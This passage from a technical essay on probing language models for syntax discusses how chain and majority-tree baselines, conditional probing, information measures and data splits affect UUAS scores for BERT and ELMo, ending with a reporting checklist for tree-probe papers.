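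The result is also unstable where the baseline is nearly perfect. If the majority tree gets 19 of 20 links right at some length, one link more or less changes the share by 100 points. Adding up the links over all lengths before dividing avoids this. For long sentences, noisy counts can make the majority tree a worse guess than it could be, which makes the probe look better than it is.

Subtraction can also understate what a language model represents. The model may represent the link between "the" and "dog", but if the majority tree also contains that link, it adds nothing to the corrected score. A small lead over the majority tree is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks syntax.

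### Links that the majority tree misses

A researcher who has the predicted trees can score the probe only on true links that are absent from the majority tree, which gets 0% on them by definition. This correction requires no new training, but it is still a proposal for tree probes.

The earlier calculation for BERT-base and the chain works with any baseline, and it requires only the overall scores, not the predicted trees. If the baseline finds a share b of the true links and the probe finds a share p, the probe must have found at least (p − b)/(1 − b) of the links that the baseline missed. This minimum equals the share of error removed.

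In the ten sentences, the majority tree misses seven of the 40 links. A probe that scores 85% finds 34 links, so it must have found at least one of the seven. It could also have found all seven and missed six of the 33 that the majority tree gets right. The overall score is the same in both cases.

A high score on the missed links is not enough by itself, because a fixed tree can get one without using any words. The tree with the links 1–5, 2–5, 3–4 and 4–5 finds all seven missed links because it contains the less common links. But it gets only 17 of the 40 links overall, and only seven of the 30 links it predicts outside the majority tree are right. A researcher should therefore report the overall UUAS and this last proportion (here 23%) next to the score on missed links.

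### What published scores guarantee

The chain baseline misses the true links between non-adjacent words, which make up 51.1% of the true links in the Penn Treebank. The table shows the formula applied to Hewitt and Manning's published scores.

| Vectors | UUAS | Non-adjacent links found, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted averages | 51.7% | 5% |
| Untrained recurrent network | 59.8% | 21% |
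| ELMo, first layer above the bottom | 77.0% | 55% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 60% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 66% |

For BERT-large, the calculation is 33.6/51.1.

The minimums don't measure the differences between the models, because every probe in the table could have found all the non-adjacent links and missed some adjacent ones. The untrained network is probably near its minimum, since its trees were mostly close to the chain. Counting the correct non-adjacent links in the predicted trees would give the actual numbers.

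The calculation requires both scores to come from the same test sentences and to count every link equally. If each score were instead an average of per-sentence scores, the minimum would apply to a weighted share in which links in short sentences count for more.

Punctuation also affects which words count as adjacent. Because the scoring ignores punctuation, the bound treats two words with a comma between them as neighbours, provided the chain also skips the comma. Vigneaux and colleagues note that in their version of this evaluation, removing a punctuation mark can break the true tree, and the scoring then inserts a link to reconnect it. These inserted links have no grammatical label, and they leave them out of their counts for each relation.

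A larger problem is that a position-only guess can also find non-adjacent links. Nine of the 40 links in the ten sentences are non-adjacent, and the majority tree finds five of them, or 56%. The 66% for BERT-large therefore shows that its probe does more than reproduce the chain, but the probe could still be reproducing typical trees.

Rules about word classes could also account for some of these links. In "a morning flight", a probe can link "a" to "flight" if it has learned that determiners attach to a following noun and that the last noun in a row is usually the head. The untrained network's 59.8% already includes some links found by such rules. With that score as the baseline, BERT-large's probe must have found at least 22.7/40.2, or 56%, of the links that the untrained network's probe missed. This is a stronger result than the 66%, although word classes and positions may be easier to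 read from BERT's vectors than from the untrained network's.

### Equal weight for each distance or relation

A third correction changes the average. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that UUAS is an average of the scores for individual relations, weighted by how many links each relation has. If the links fall into K groups and the probe finds a share A_k of group k, an equally weighted score is

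(A_1 + A_2 + … + A_K) / K

If the groups are distances from 1 to 10, the chain scores 10%, because it contains every link at distance 1 and none of the longer ones. Its UUAS on the Penn Treebank is almost five times as high. An equally weighted score would therefore show much more clearly the steep drop that Diego-Simón and colleagues found within the first three words. The majority tree would still get some credit for common links at distances 2 and 3, so it should be scored the same way.

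Grouping by relation removes less of the skew. In Vigneaux and colleagues' data, three relations (fixed expressions, possessive endings and verb particles) link adjacent words at least 90% of the time. In eight others, at least 90% of links span no more than two words. A probe that favours short links could do well on all eleven, which make up over a quarter of the relations.

Equal weights also give small groups a lot of influence. The Penn Treebank test set has 5,376 links to prepositions and 11 to discourse markers such as "well". In an equally weighted average over relations, one discourse link would have the same weight as about 489 preposition links. If the probe found about half of the 11, the standard error of its score on that relation would be around 15 percentage points.

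Tree-probing studies have already applied part of this correction. Vigneaux and colleagues plot accuracy against distance, giving equal weight to each relation that has at least five links at that distance. This curve is more useful than a single average, as long as each point is shown with its number of links.

### Conditional probing

The corrections so far compare a finished probe with a baseline. Conditional probing instead gives the baseline's information to the probe and measures what the language model's vectors add. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) developed the method for other linguistic properties, and it could be adapted to trees.

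Let Y be the tree, B the sentence length and word positions, and R the language model's vectors. H(Y|B) is the uncertainty about the tree that remains once B is known, measured as entropy, and H(Y|B,R) is what remains once R is known as well. The contribution of R is

H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,R)

To estimate it, one trains two probes that output probabilities. The first receives B with zeros in place of R, and the second receives both B and R. The estimate is the average −log₂ of the probability that the first probe gives to the correct answer on test sentences, minus the same average for the second probe.

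In the ten invented sentences, length and position leave 1.85 bits of uncertainty about the tree. If a probe with R always gives the correct tree a probability of 0.8, its remaining uncertainty is 0.32 bits, so R adds about 1.5 bits beyond length and position.

This differs from training one probe on R alone, another on B alone, and subtracting their scores. Suppose each word's vector contained the type of sentence it came from but not the word's position. A probe on these vectors alone could not tell the words of a sentence apart and would do worse than the majority tree, so the difference would be negative. If the probe also had the positions, it could get every tree right. Hewitt and colleagues make the same argument with a representation that contains only the parts of speech that cannot be guessed from the word itself.

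The result depends on the kind of probe. In a structural probe, a sentence type that is the same for every word would cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues define uncertainty as what remains after using the best probe of a chosen kind, such as a linear one. They require only that the probe be able to ignore any of its inputs, so extra information cannot make the best probe worse. A trained probe may still do worse on test sentences because of overfitting.

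### Adapting it to trees

Hewitt and colleagues tested their method on five properties, including the label of the link between a word and its head. Their B was a vector for the word without its context. For the two upper layers of ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave 0.99 and 0.81 bits of information about these labels, while conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87. Conditional probing therefore reduced the gap between the layers from 0.18 bits to 0.13. In RoBERTa, it showed that the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the later layers was only a loss of information available from the word itself.

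If UUAS falls in a model's upper layers, those layers may encode less syntax, or only less information about word position. Conditioning on position would help distinguish the two.

The structural probe would need some changes. First, its predicted distances would have to be converted into probabilities. One way is to give each possible tree a probability proportional to e^(−L), where L is the total predicted length of its links. The matrix-tree theorem gives the sum of e^(−L) over all trees as a single determinant, so there is no need to list them.

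Predicting each link separately would be simpler but would count some uncertainty more than once. In the ten sentences, the uncertainties of the individual links add up to 4.17 bits, but the uncertainty of the whole tree is only 1.85 bits. The sum is larger because the links constrain one another. For example, a tree that contains 3–5 and 4–5 cannot also contain 3–4.

B must also be encoded so that the probe can use it. Sentence length doesn't cancel out if each combination of sentence length and word position has its own coordinate, which takes 1,265 coordinates for sentences of 5 to 50 words. The matrix can then place words independently for each sentence length, and 64 dimensions are enough to reproduce any majority tree for up to 50 words.

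Conditioning on position removes only the part of the score that position explains. B should also include context-free word vectors, to remove the part that simple rules about words explain. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used such vectors only in a separate baseline probe.

### Other information measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measure how much information is lost when a control function strips something from the vectors. A typical control function replaces a word's vector with one that depends only on the word and not on its context. If T is the property to predict and c the control function, the gain is

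I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To correct for the skew, c would keep only length and position.

In practice, the researcher trains one probe on R and another on c(R), then takes the difference between their average losses. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the error in this estimate is the difference between the two probes' distances from the true probabilities, so the errors cancel if those distances are equal. Hewitt and colleagues note that this procedure amounts to ordinary baseline subtraction.

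Pimentel and colleagues argue that, with perfect probes, the gain depends on the language and not on the representation. In the grammar of three-word phrases, reading the words reduces the uncertainty about the tree from 0.72 to 0.32 bits, so the gain would be 0.40 bits for any vectors from which the sentence can be recovered. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that assigns each sentence its own number, which has as much mutual information with the probed property as BERT's vectors do but is far less useful. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target and that researchers should restrict the kind of probe.

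Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, measures how many bits it takes to transmit both the probe and the correct labels. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the total is small. This penalises a probe for memorising, but a preference for neighbouring words takes very few bits to transmit, so the skew would still improve the result. Researchers would need to measure the description length of the position-only guess for comparison. Hewitt and colleagues say the method can be combined with conditional probing.

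Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that description length adds much for simple probes with plenty of data. The code length needed to transmit a probe with p parameters trained on n examples is then about (p/2) log n. This length is the same for a trained and an untrained language model, so only the fit to the labels differs.

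### Separating the training and test sentences

Another approach is to test the probe on examples that differ from what is typical in its training data. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained a probe to predict the relation between two linked words in EWT from BERT-base vectors. They trained it only on adjacent words and tested it on words more than four positions apart. Its highest accuracy in any layer was 46%. Adding links of length 2 to the training data raised the maximum to 62%, while a probe trained on links of all lengths reached up to 85% on the same test.

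Randomly removing half the examples lowered the score by no more than about a point, so the smaller training set is not the main cause. But some relations, such as adverbial clauses, seldom join adjacent words, so the probe may have seen few examples of their labels. Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that the vectors may still contain the information when the probe fails, because the probe may have relied on other features that worked in training.

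Splitting by sentence length had a smaller effect. A probe trained on sentences under 17 words and tested on sentences over 29 words scored up to 8 points lower than one trained and tested on all lengths.

Neither split transfers easily to tree prediction. If every link in the training trees joined adjacent words, every tree would be the chain, and the probe would learn the shortcut the split was meant to expose. A length split is more practical. It rules out the majority tree, which has no counts for unseen lengths, but not the chain, which works at any length.

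One could also keep the same tree from appearing in both training and test data. Suppose the test set is the four of the ten sentences that are like "The dog chased a cat". The majority tree of the other six still gets three of the four links right in each, or 75%, because different trees share links. The baseline therefore has to be recalculated for each split.

Such splits should compare sentences of the same length. When Anderson and colleagues grouped sentences by length, they found that repeated tree shapes affected parsing accuracy for only a small subset of sentences. In Krasner and colleagues' data, the repeated trees were shorter and had an average depth of 2.2 links instead of 4.8 and an average link length of 2 words instead of 3.3. Without controlling for these differences, a split would mostly compare easy sentences with hard ones.

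Krasner and colleagues also varied the training data for parsers tested on Faroese. They built training sets of equal size, one of which had only one sentence per tree shape. Parsers trained on this set generally did as well as those trained on a random sample, and often better on test sentences with new shapes. Probes could use such a set too, but it would change little for long sentences, whose trees are nearly all different already. Even without repeated trees, links between neighbouring words would remain common.

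### Removing test items that a shortcut can solve

Ray Choudhury and Kalra studied shortcuts in 17 datasets used for probing. They removed test items that also occurred in training with only one label, because a probe could have memorised them. The table shows accuracy on the remaining EWT items for BERT and for a randomly initialised copy.

| Task | Probe | BERT | Random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
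| Name the relation between two linked words | Linear | 69.4% | 32.6% |
| Name the relation between two linked words | One hidden layer | 80.6% | 42.4% |
| Decide whether two words are linked | Linear | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| Decide whether two words are linked | One hidden layer | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Removing these items leaves a wide gap between BERT and its random copy on labels, but only a narrow one on links. This pattern would be expected if position helped the probes find links, because removing familiar word pairs does not remove positional cues. However, the linear probe is a poor test of this explanation because it receives the average of the two word vectors, from which it cannot calculate how far apart the words are. The probe with a hidden layer may be able to calculate this distance, and the random copy scores 10 points higher with it than with the linear probe.

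Dropping the links that the majority tree gets right would remove the positional shortcut in the same way, which again means scoring only the links that tree misses. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's results are a reason to include an untrained network in that comparison, since a filter for one shortcut can leave another in place.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that presents a tree-probe score as evidence of syntax should report:

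- the treebank, annotation scheme, sentence lengths and treatment of punctuation
- the scores of the chain, the majority tree and an untrained copy of the network on the same test sentences
- the probe's lead over the majority tree at each length, and the share of remaining error it removes overall
- the share of links missing from the majority tree that the probe finds, and how many of its own links outside that tree are correct
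- accuracy by distance and by relation, with the number of links in each group
- selectivity or another test for memorised words and, if a fixed algorithm builds the trees, its score on random input
- the predicted trees themselves, from which other researchers can calculate most of these figures
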